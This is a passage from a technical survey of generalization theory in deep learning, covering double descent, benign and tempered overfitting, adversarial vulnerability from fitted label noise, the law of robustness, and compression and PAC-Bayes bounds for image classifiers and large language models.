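Nakkiran and colleagues connect the three versions through effective model complexity, which they define as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure achieves, on average, close to zero training error. They conjecture that increasing this complexity reliably lowers test error unless it is close to the number of training examples, in which case test error may rise or fall. Unlike VC dimension, effective model complexity depends on the labels and the length of training, as it must, because label noise moves the peak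 in test error and longer training can carry a network past it. They don't specify how close the two numbers must be before added complexity can raise test error, and the only way to find a procedure's effective complexity is to run it.

Large language models see far more text in their main training than they could memorize, so by this measure that training happens below the threshold. The second descent therefore doesn't explain why larger models predict text better. Belkin and colleagues made a similar point about ImageNet, estimating that interpolation might take a billion weights. Their estimate is probably too high for classification, since Zhang and colleagues' network came close to interpolating ImageNet with far fewer weights, even on random labels. Double descent is more likely to matter when developers train a large model further on a small data set.

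### Linear regression on 100 examples

Linear regression is simple enough to show where the peak comes from. The model multiplies each of p features by a weight and adds up the results, and training minimizes the squared error on n examples. If there are fewer features than examples, one set of weights is normally best. If there are more, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent also reaches this solution if it starts from zero.

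Suppose two examples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and both true weights are 1. The correct labels are 2 and 2.01. If noise raises the second label to 2.11, the only exact fit has weights of −9 and 11, because a difference of 0.01 between the features has to produce a difference of 0.11 between the labels. For a new input (1, −1), this fit predicts −20 instead of 0. If we add an irrelevant third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, the minimum-norm solution has weights of about 1, 1 and 0.1, because a small third weight is enough to fit the noise.

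Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error for independent Gaussian features of equal variance. If the model includes every feature that matters, noise in the training labels adds this much to the expected squared error, in units of the noise variance σ²:

p/(n − p − 1) when p ≤ n − 2

n/(p − n − 1) when p ≥ n + 2

Between these ranges the expected error is infinite. Above the threshold the error also includes a bias term, ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), where ‖β‖², the sum of the squared true weights, measures the strength of the signal. The n examples provide information about the true weights in only n of the p directions. The minimum-norm solution sets the components in the other directions to zero, so on average it misses a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal.

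When a model leaves out relevant features, their effect on the labels acts as additional noise. The last column of the table includes this noise, assuming that 1,000 features matter, that the model uses a random selection of p of them, and that the total signal is 25 times the noise variance.

| Features (p), with n = 100 | Variance term | Share of included signal missed | Total expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
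| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 2,330 |
| 102 | 100 | 0.02 | 2,370 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 44.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 23.6 |

Above the threshold, adding features reduces the variance and leaves out less of the signal, but the model recovers a smaller share of the signal in the features it includes. Here the first two effects outweigh the third, so the largest model has the lowest test error. Belkin, Hsu and Xu show that a model with all D features beats every model below the threshold if the ratio of signal to noise exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is 1.11 in this case. But a model that always predicts zero has an error of 26, and the best model reduces this only to 23.6, because a model trained on 100 examples can recover only a tenth of a signal spread evenly over 1,000 directions.

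Adding parameters can also increase test error. Suppose the whole signal comes from 50 known features. A model with only those features has an error of 2.02, while a model with all 1,000 features still has an error of 23.6. The formulas therefore don't imply that the second descent ends lower than the first.

Large models can do much better than this when the features are unequal. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fit curves using polynomials scaled so that a high-degree one needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The minimum-norm solution therefore fits as much of the data as possible with low-degree polynomials and uses high-degree ones mainly to fit noise. In their examples, the error below the threshold depends strongly on the number of polynomials and not on their scaling, while well above it the scaling matters and the number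 hardly does. The learner still needs a suitable inductive bias, but in this regime the bias comes from the scaling instead of the number of parameters.

### Removing the peak

The peak comes from fitting noisy data exactly with barely enough parameters, so regularization should reduce it. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues studied ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020). Without the penalty, noise contributes σ²/γ² to the error in each direction, where γ measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. Near the threshold some γ is close to zero, so this term becomes very large. With the best λ, the expected error in each direction is σ²/(γ² + λ), which stays bounded even when γ is close to zero.

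"Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2020) proves that, for independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the expected test error of ridge regression with the best regularization strength λ never rises as the model or the data set grows. In the paper's experiments with five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew when the best weight decay was chosen for each size. The guarantee doesn't extend to every distribution. The paper gives a counterexample with two features, one of them rare and very noisy, in which a second training example slightly increases the expected error even with the best λ.

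The peak seems to result mostly from too little regularization. But even with tuned regularization, the largest models do at least as well as the smaller ones, so test error does not rise at large model sizes as it does in the classical U-shaped curve.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, question whether double descent contradicts the classical curve, at least outside deep learning. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for decision trees, but they enlarged a single tree until it fitted the data and then averaged more and more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the size and the number of trees separately. Error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as tree size increased, and it never rose as the number of trees increased. The peak appeared where the experiment switched from enlarging a tree to adding more trees, so switching earlier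 could move or remove it.

Linear regression has a less obvious switch. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to fitting n weights, one for each direction in which the training inputs vary. Additional features improve those directions but don't add more weights to fit.

Curth and colleagues therefore replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. All the methods they studied predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is the sum of the squared weights for each test input, averaged over the test inputs and multiplied by n, the number of training examples. For a method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples, this gives n/k. When they plotted test error against this number, the curves for trees, boosting (which adds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors) and linear regression all became U-shaped again.

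In the regression example above, the effective number of parameters is exactly 100 times the variance term. It is 102 for the model with 50 features, 10,000 for the model with 102 features, and 11 for the model with 1,000. This makes sense of the second descent, but it also makes the U-shaped curve less impressive, because where variance causes most of the error, a measure proportional to the variance must rise with the error. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, so they have not shown that the curves for ResNets and transformers would become U-shaped when plotted against this measure.

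### What happens inside networks near the peak

Two studies from 2026 examine deep networks more directly. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, treat prediction as data encoding. If a model assigns probability q to the correct label, encoding that label takes −ln q nats, a unit of information, so the average test loss is an average code length.

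The loss above the unavoidable minimum is provably at most the sum of four terms. The first reflects the mismatch between the true distribution and the closest model in the class. The second, the batch regret, is the extra loss that even the best predictor incurs because the correct model in the class is unknown. The third is the extra loss from using a particular prior, meaning an initial weighting of the possible models. The fourth is the gap between one trained network and a Bayesian average, which combines the predictions of many networks, weighted by the prior and by how well each network fits the data. The batch regret cannot shrink as the class grows, so it cannot cause the second descent.

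To see whether the last term causes the peak, Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels. The mismatch term is then zero, since a network can represent the truth by giving every class a probability of 10%. Near the peak, ordinary trained networks had an average test loss of 8.659 nats, which means they typically gave the actual label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. An approximate Bayesian average over networks of the same size had a loss of 2.303 nats, which is ln 10, the best possible value. The architecture and data were the same, so much of the peak came from relying on a single, very overconfident network.

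Averaging ordinary networks also helps, but it can take many of them. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged 32 networks trained with 20% label noise, the peak disappeared. With random labels, averaging 16 networks made the peak smaller but did not remove it. Cheng and Spiegel do not show that their bound is tight for deep networks, and their Bayesian average is only approximate. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any safety measure that uses a network's output confidence to decide which cases a human should review.

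In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) studied double descent over training time. They trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the labels wrong. All three networks learned the correctly labelled images first and the mislabelled ones later, and by the end they fitted both about equally well. Only the seven-layer network showed double descent, so fitting the noise was evidently not enough to produce it. That network's test loss rose until about 7,000 passes through the data and then began to fall.

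Kubo and colleagues then compared the networks' internal activations for correctly labelled and mislabelled images of the same class. As training went on, the two sets of activations became less alike, especially in the later layers and in the two deeper networks. In those networks, test images that were classified correctly produced activations like those of correctly labelled training images, while misclassified test images produced activations like those of mislabelled training images. This fits the idea that a network can store exceptions separately from the rule, but also suggests that the stored exceptions can affect new inputs.

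One proposed explanation is that the second descent begins when the network compresses the general pattern into a small part of itself, leaving the rest free to memorize noise. The main evidence is a single neuron in the second layer whose activation became very large at about the time the test loss started to fall. However, similar neurons appeared late in training in the two networks without double descent, and the five-layer network separated the two kinds of image about as well as the seven-layer one. The explanation is plausible, but so far the evidence for it is a correlation in one network.

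### Parameter count and simplicity

Double descent is strong evidence that parameter count is a poor measure of capacity. In the regression example, models with 102 and 1,000 weights both fit the same 100 examples exactly, but the variance term is 100 for the smaller model and 0.11 for the larger. A developer therefore cannot tell from a network's size whether it will overfit. Near the threshold, a good test result may not carry over to a slightly larger network, a longer training run or a bigger data set.

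Belkin and colleagues describe the second descent as a form of Occam's razor, since a larger class contains smoother functions that fit the data exactly, and these have smaller norms. When they fitted a curve to ten points, the norm fell from about 695 with 40 random features to 159 with 4,000, and the curve looked smoother. This is evidence about the smoothness of the fitted function, and it doesn't establish that larger networks learn simpler algorithms.

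They also proved a bound that links a small norm to low error when the labels contain no noise. But the bound improves with the number of examples n only through (n/ln n)^(1/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. For digits with 784 pixels, this is 1.009 with 10,000 examples and 1.023 with a billion, so the theorem explains very little about the digit experiments. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally to calling a small norm "simplicity". They argue that the classical guarantees concern a *class* of models, whereas a small norm is a property of one model, and that expecting a small norm to help is a substantive assumption about the problem.

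A small norm does not imply a short algorithm either. The minimum-norm model with 1,000 features generally uses all 1,000 weights and reproduces the noise in every training label. Kubo and colleagues' seven-layer network had learned most of about 15,000 wrong labels by the time its test loss was falling, so what it computed included many exceptions as well as a rule. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has taken double descent as evidence that larger networks favour simpler solutions, a premise in his case for worrying about misaligned goals. None of these experiments measured how long or complicated the networks' learned algorithms were, so they cannot establish that premise.

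## Benign overfitting: fitting noise at little cost to average error

Far above the interpolation threshold, a model can sometimes fit noisy labels exactly and still predict new data almost as well as any model could. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) named this behaviour in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* and worked out when it occurs in that setting. Their answer depends on how the inputs vary in different directions, and it also explains what happens to the fitted noise.

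### Where linear regression puts the noise

The theorem again concerns the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest weights. Inputs usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along perpendicular directions, sorted from largest to smallest (formally, the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix). Two numbers, both called effective ranks, describe the directions that remain after removing the k strongest:

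r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

Each number roughly counts the remaining directions, giving less weight to those with little variance. If D directions remain with equal variance, both numbers equal D. If one direction has nearly all the remaining variance, both are close to 1.

The index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where n is the number of training examples and b is a constant greater than 1. It separates the k* strongest directions from a tail of weak ones. If k* is below a certain fraction of n, label noise of variance σ² adds an expected squared error of

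σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

up to constant factors. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is the cost of the noise in the tail, and it is small only if the tail has far more than n effective directions. So fitting noise is cheap when the noise can spread over many directions that are unimportant for prediction. Bartlett and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If k* is too large, the noise costs at least a constant fraction of σ².

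For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, one strong direction with variance 1, and a million weak directions with variance 0.00001 each. Then r₀ is 11, but r₁ and R₁ are both one million, so k* = 1. The formula gives 1/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.002. Fitting all 1,000 noisy labels exactly therefore adds about 0.2% of the noise variance to the average error, up to constants. A direct calculation for Gaussian inputs also gives about 0.2%, so the constants are close to 1 here.

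As in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, the weak parts of any two inputs are almost at right angles, so fitting the noise in one example hardly affects predictions for others and adds little to average error. On a new input, the noise fitted in the weak directions typically shifts the prediction by only 3% of the noise's standard deviation.

The model must also keep the signal, which requires r₀ to be small compared with n. In the example, the weak directions act like a ridge penalty equal to their total variance of 10, which shrinks the weight on the strong direction by 1%. If each weak direction had a variance of 0.001, their total variance would be 1,000, which would halve the weight. The model would then miss a quarter of the signal, although the noise would still add very little error. The earlier regression with 1,000 equal features and 100 examples had the same problem.

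The tail must therefore have many directions but limited total variance. This is hard to achieve with infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution. Overfitting is never benign if the variance of the k-th direction is proportional to 1/k^α, but it is benign if the variance is proportional to 1/(k ln²(k+1)). The condition is much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Then adding a small, equal amount of variance in every direction can be enough.

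Sterkenburg and colleagues find that the link between a small norm and generalization is unproved elsewhere. The theorem proves it, but only for data whose variance is spread in this way. Each input must also be a linear transformation of independent components without heavy tails. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that when the learner minimizes other norms, such as the sum of absolute weights, Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different results.

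### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Overfitting can also cause a lasting increase in test error without making a model useless. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their test error changes as the number of training examples grows without limit.

| Type | Limit of test error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best possible error | Kernel regression with a ridge penalty |
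| Tempered | Worse than the best possible, but finite and better than chance | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Infinite in regression, chance level in classification | Regression at the peak of double descent |

For kernel regression without a penalty, the type of overfitting depends on how quickly the variances of the kernel's features fall. If the i-th largest variance falls as 1/i^α with α above 1, the squared error tends to ασ², where σ² is the noise variance and the lowest possible error. For ReLU networks in the infinite-width limit, where training behaves like kernel regression, α is 1 + 1/d for inputs with d dimensions. The excess error is about σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions and 0.1% in a thousand, so tempered overfitting can look benign when d is large. The formulas come from approximations used in statistical physics, and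 they closely match Mallinar and colleagues' experiments.

Deep networks trained to interpolate showed tempered overfitting in these experiments. In one, Mallinar and colleagues trained a large ResNet to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more training data did not reduce it to zero. In the classification experiments, error on correctly labelled test images approached roughly the share of flipped labels. A method that copies the label of the nearest training example would have about the same error, because it would copy the flipped labels too.

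Early stopping brought networks close to benign behaviour. When ResNets were trained to tell 0s from 1s in photographs of house numbers, it brought their test error towards zero as the training set grew, even with many wrong labels. In a simpler regression task, a network's test error came close to the best possible early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise.

So the usual description of deep networks as benign overfitters understates how much fitting noise increases their average error, at least for the small and medium-sized image datasets in these experiments. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly on other tasks or at much larger scale.

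### Proofs beyond linear models

Some proofs of benign overfitting cover neural networks, but they need restrictive conditions. Mallinar and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Frei and colleagues that two-layer networks can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible error. The proof requires the number of examples to be at most on the order of the number of input dimensions. Lavie and colleagues explain that the results for linear models carry over almost unchanged to very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. Practical networks are often far from this limit because their internal features change as they learn.

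In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) give an account that allows for such changes. They treat a network's outputs on all its training examples as one vector and divide the directions in which it can move into two groups. The signal channel contains the directions in which training reduced the loss, and the reservoir contains those in which it made no progress. They prove that error in the reservoir does not affect predictions on any test set, and describe benign overfitting as label noise in the reservoir.

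This theorem covers less than the description suggests. Error in the reservoir is error that training has not removed, so a network that has fitted every noisy label under squared loss has no noise left there. All the fitted noise is in the signal channel, where Litman and Guo need a different argument. Real patterns push the network in the same direction in batch after batch, so their effect grows in proportion to the training time T, while random differences between batches partly cancel and their effect grows only as √T. Noise also has a steady effect that grows with T, but it is about √n times smaller than that of real patterns. That last step assumes replacing a couple of training examples would hardly change the relevant gradients, which is close to assuming that the network doesn't memorize much.

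The theory therefore gives a plausible reason why fitting noise may add little to average error, but it does not establish that practical interpolating networks overfit benignly. Its strongest result concerns noise that the network never fitted. Such noise cannot cause wrong predictions on any input, so the result does not address the hidden errors that matter for safety, which come from noise that the network did fit.

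### Errors that the average hides

An interpolating model reproduces every wrong label in its training set when it receives the same input again. In the regression example, the fitted noise hardly affects a typical new input, but it does affect inputs close to a corrupted training example. If an input shares the strong part of that example and 90% of its weak part, the prediction contains about 90% of the label error. A random test input is almost never that close to a training example in a million dimensions, so even a very large test set would probably miss the problem.

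*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case, a classifier that is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled training points, where it returns the wrong labels. If the inputs vary continuously, the chance of drawing one of those exact points is zero, so the classifier's true error is zero. Such a classifier would satisfy a claim about average error but not a claim that the system never fails disastrously on rare inputs. The difference matters in practice when users can repeat a training input, or when an attacker has planted wrong labels to create a backdoor.

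Distribution shift can also increase the error caused by fitted noise. If the weak directions in the regression example had a hundred times their original variance when the model was used, the noise stored there would add an error of about 0.1σ² instead of 0.001σ². A test set drawn from the original distribution would not reveal this increase. Like the capacity bounds, the theorem does not cover a model's goals.

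### Small changes that exploit fitted noise

An adversary can combine the errors stored at many training points. Suppose the noise variance and the true weight on the strong direction in the regression example are both 1. The vector of true weights then has length 1, but the fitted vector has length about 10, almost all of it in the weak directions. If an adversary changes an input in the worst direction by a tenth of the typical input length, the prediction moves by about 3.3. This is about a hundred times the typical effect of the noise stored in the weak directions on the prediction for a random input.

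In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) found the same asymmetry in a similar model without label noise. They make their predictors overshoot the training labels to learn the strong direction from few examples, which leaves unwanted weight in the weak directions. Only the average squared size of this weight affects predictions on random inputs, but an adversary can align a change to the input with all of it.

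*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves a further result in the setting studied by Bartlett and colleagues. As the number of examples n grows, the minimum-norm solution's ordinary excess error tends to zero, but its error under adversarial perturbations of a fixed size grows without limit, even though the true rule is robust. The result requires that the label noise not be too small compared with the total variance of the weak directions divided by n. Without noise, the minimum-norm solution is a projection of the true weights, and the vulnerability disappears. Hao and Zhang extend the result to very wide two-layer networks whose training behaves like kernel regression.

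A ridge penalty reduces the vulnerability but increases the ordinary error. In the regression example, a penalty of 90 would cut the length of the fitted weights from about 10 to 1.4, while raising the excess error from about 0.2% to 0.9% of the noise variance. Many developers would accept that trade. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions on the data and the signal, whatever penalty is used, either the adversarial error diverges as the data grow or the ordinary excess error becomes arbitrarily many times larger than the interpolating solution's. The ordinary error could still be small in absolute terms, which makes this result less discouraging.

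Sanyal and colleagues prove a result about every classifier that fits its noisy training labels, however it was trained. They assume that much of the data lies in a limited number of small regions, each with a reasonable share of the probability and only one true class. With enough examples, every region is likely to contain at least one mislabelled training point, so any input in the region is close to a point that the classifier gets wrong. With 1,000 equally likely regions and 1% of labels flipped, the theorem requires about a million examples to guarantee this with 95% confidence.

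In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) drop the assumptions about regions and prove that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable if the inputs lie in a bounded region and there are enough training examples. For handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.2, the proof requires roughly 10^784 examples, but experiments found strong effects with only 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal show that the bound cannot be improved much without further assumptions, since in high dimensions some classifiers can fit an enormous number of noisy labels and remain robust on nearly all inputs. The vulnerability of actual networks must therefore depend on which interpolating solution training selects, or on special properties of the data. In their experiments, mistakes by human labellers did less damage than random label flips at the same rate.

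*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that linear classifiers trained on adversarially altered inputs can fit noisy labels while keeping both ordinary and adversarial error close to the best possible, provided the alterations are moderate. A model that fits noise can therefore still be robust, though low average error is not evidence that it is.

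### Why smooth interpolation needs many parameters

If fitted noise makes a model sensitive to small changes, one might expect smaller models to be safer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show why a small model can be worse. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that causes it. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level, then, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the noise and the closeness of fit,

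L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters can fit the labels, but keeping L bounded requires about nd parameters. The theorem applies when the labels contain noise, the weights are not extremely large, and the model's output changes smoothly with the weights. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and similar distributions in high dimensions that makes any smooth function nearly constant over most inputs.

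The proof uses the same union bound as the finite-class formula. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can fit n random labels of +1 or −1 only if it takes both values often. But isoperimetry implies that at least one of the values has probability at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a class of N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a class with ln N = p, so a fit is very unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/p.

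Hao and Zhang's result, in which a hugely overparameterized model is fragile, is consistent with the law because their model is linear. A linear model has exactly one weight per input dimension, so p = d, and the law gives L ≥ √n regardless of the number of dimensions. Adding weak directions therefore never brings it closer to the nd parameters it would need. A nonlinear network can have far more parameters than input dimensions.

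Later work has extended the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves it, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with no limit on the weights. Shmalo also constructed a smooth network with 2n hidden units that fits n well-separated examples in high dimensions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, which also need on the order of nd parameters to be accurate on the training data and stable. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers several outputs and examples that depend on one another.

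Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on handwritten digits. They guessed that the images' effective dimension is between 15 and 150, in which case the law predicts that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, networks became robust at between 200,000 and three million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative because they also had to guess the noise level, and because the experiments used a different measure of robustness.

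The law gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) points out that having enough parameters means only that such a fit may exist. Training could still return a much less smooth one, so a developer cannot infer robustness from a network's size.

The law also applies only to models that fit their data more closely than the noise level, so stopping training earlier can avoid it. Sanyal and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial inputs left some mislabelled images unfitted, but also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels. A learning procedure can have difficulty distinguishing a picture of a rare-looking dog from a picture of a cat mislabelled as a dog, so a method that avoids memorizing mislabelled images may also fail to learn unusual ones.

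## Compression bounds: guarantees from how briefly a trained network can be described

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how well it will generalize, as double descent and benign overfitting both show. Compression bounds instead use the length of a description sufficient to reconstruct the trained model. Some large networks have surprisingly short descriptions, and for these the bounds can be informative even where bounds based on VC dimension are vacuous.

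### Giving each model its own margin

Suppose that before seeing any data, someone writes down a code that assigns each model a string of bits. No string may be the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where a string ends. If b is the length of a model's string, then Kraft's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the values of 2^(−b) for all the models add up to at most 1.

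The union bound for a finite class gives every model the same share of the permitted failure probability δ. Here a model with a b-bit string gets a share of δ·2^(−b) instead, and the shares still add up to at most δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a model's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of training examples. Setting this equal to the model's share and solving for ε gives

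ε = √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound limits the gap for every model at once, so it holds for whichever model training returns. It is essentially the finite-class formula when all the strings have the same length. Allowing different lengths gives a model with a short string a tight guarantee even when the class is infinite.

The strings need to be very short. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap falls below 1 only when the string is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, and reaches five percentage points only at 356 bits. A million weights of 32 bits each take up 4 megabytes, so such a network must be compressed by a factor of more than 200 before the bound is informative.

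The code may depend on anything except the training data. For example, it can use the architecture, the random starting weights, or even another network trained on different data. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) summarizes the method as training a model in any way, measuring its training error and the size of its stored file, and putting both into the formula. Encoding the file so that its end is recognizable adds only a little to its length.

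Unlike VC dimension, description length distinguishes real labels from random ones. Anyone with the training images and a network that fits their labels can recover the labels by running the network. A network that fits 50,000 random labels in ten classes must therefore have a description of at least about 166,000 bits. This makes the bound at least 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing that generalizes. Real labels follow patterns, so a network can fit them with a much shorter description.

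### PAC-Bayes bounds and flat regions

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the same idea from one model to a probability distribution over models. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Someone chooses a prior distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. The resulting stochastic network draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction. In the bound, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P, takes the place of b ln 2:

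true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

For example, take a single weight with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. If the network works only when the weight lies in a particular interval of width 1/1,024, Q has to concentrate there, and the divergence is 10 bits. If any value in a particular quarter of the range works, the divergence is 2 bits, and if the weight doesn't matter, it is zero. A network therefore takes few bits to describe if it lies in a flat region, where many weights can change a lot without raising the error.

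Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain the first informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks on a two-class version of the handwritten digits, then ran SGD again to minimize the bound itself, adjusting each weight and the amount of random variation in it. The resulting bounds on test error were between 16% and 22%. Held-out data gave bounds of about 3%, so it was a much better way to measure the networks' accuracy. The guarantee also applied to the stochastic networks, not the ones SGD had originally produced.

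### From digits to language models

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, compressed the network explicitly. They added noise to the input of one layer of a trained image classifier, a tenth as large as the input itself, and found that the noise faded as it passed through later layers. Each layer can therefore be replaced by an approximation with fewer parameters. Suppose the compressed network has q parameters with r possible values each, and its outputs on the n training examples stay within γ of the original's. The compressed network's true error is then at most the share of training examples on which the original network scores the correct answer no more than γ above the best alternative, plus a term of order √(q ln r / n).

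This improved on earlier bounds by orders of magnitude, but Arora and colleagues point out that it proves generalization only for the compressed network, which could behave differently from the original on inputs outside the training set. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended these bounds to the original network.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended compression bounds to much larger problems. It showed that error was at most 46% for handwritten digits and 96.5% for ImageNet, where random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered these bounds to 11.55% and 94.1% by training networks in a small random subspace of the weights and storing the result at low precision. The best digit classifier took up 0.38 kilobytes,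 and the ImageNet classifier took up 46.3 kilobytes.

Compression made the ImageNet network much less accurate. With a 46.3-kilobyte description and 1.28 million training images, the gap between training and test error is at most about 32 percentage points, so most of the 94.1% bound on test error must come from the compressed network's training error. The compressed network therefore misclassifies most of its training images, which makes it a poor stand-in for the original network, which classifies most test images correctly.

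The bounds above require a loss with an upper limit, but the usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, has none. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. They obtained the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. But they had to count whole documents as the independent examples, which left so little data per parameter that only extremely compressed models had informative bounds, and these models wrote poor text.

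*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) derives bounds without assuming that tokens are independent. It compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. These differences tend to cancel out over a long sequence, even though neighbouring tokens depend on one another. By counting trillions of tokens as data points instead of far fewer documents, the method gives informative bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The compression it requires is mild enough that the models still generate good text.

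The gain comes with a weaker guarantee. The bound holds the training contexts fixed and limits the average loss if each next token were redrawn. It does not directly cover new contexts, which are what a deployed model receives.

### How close the bounds are now

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound for models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. Their bound on the gap is

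C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization loss

Here C is the model's description length in bits, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the number of training tokens. V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Quantization loss is the extra training loss from storing the weights at low precision. The largest term depends on C instead of its square root, which makes the bound tighter when C is small.

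For a typical model with 50,000 possible tokens and three bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. This is informative but loose. The model predicts roughly as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and the bound guarantees only that it does no worse than choosing among 45.

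The measured bounds are for models from the open Pythia family, with weights rounded to four bits. They apply to the rounded and smoothed models, not the originals. Both Σ and the quantization loss fell as the models grew, so the bounds improved with size. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, was excluded because rounding degraded it too much.

A code that uses a fixed number of bits per weight has the same length however much the network has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead. A student model generates candidate batches of text from its own predictions, using a random seed shared by the sender and receiver. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one batch so that it looks like a sample from the teacher. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. Anyone with the starting weights, the seed and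 the list of selections can repeat the training exactly, so the selections fully describe the student.

Each selection takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits to encode. It takes almost none where the two models already agree, regardless of how many parameters they have or how unpredictable the text is. For compute-optimal language models, the total was about one bit per parameter. With that figure and Finzi and colleagues' typical value of Σ, the formula above gives a gap of 0.7 nats, down from about 2.1 nats at four bits per parameter.

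Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. In the compute-optimal setting, the number of bits per parameter fell as the models grew, and if that trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, then worsened as the model began to memorize. These results are much better evidence than parameter counts that large language models learn something compressible. However, the guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher. For large batches, finding the selections needed to transmit a real model would also take far too long, and the experiments only calculate how long the description would be.

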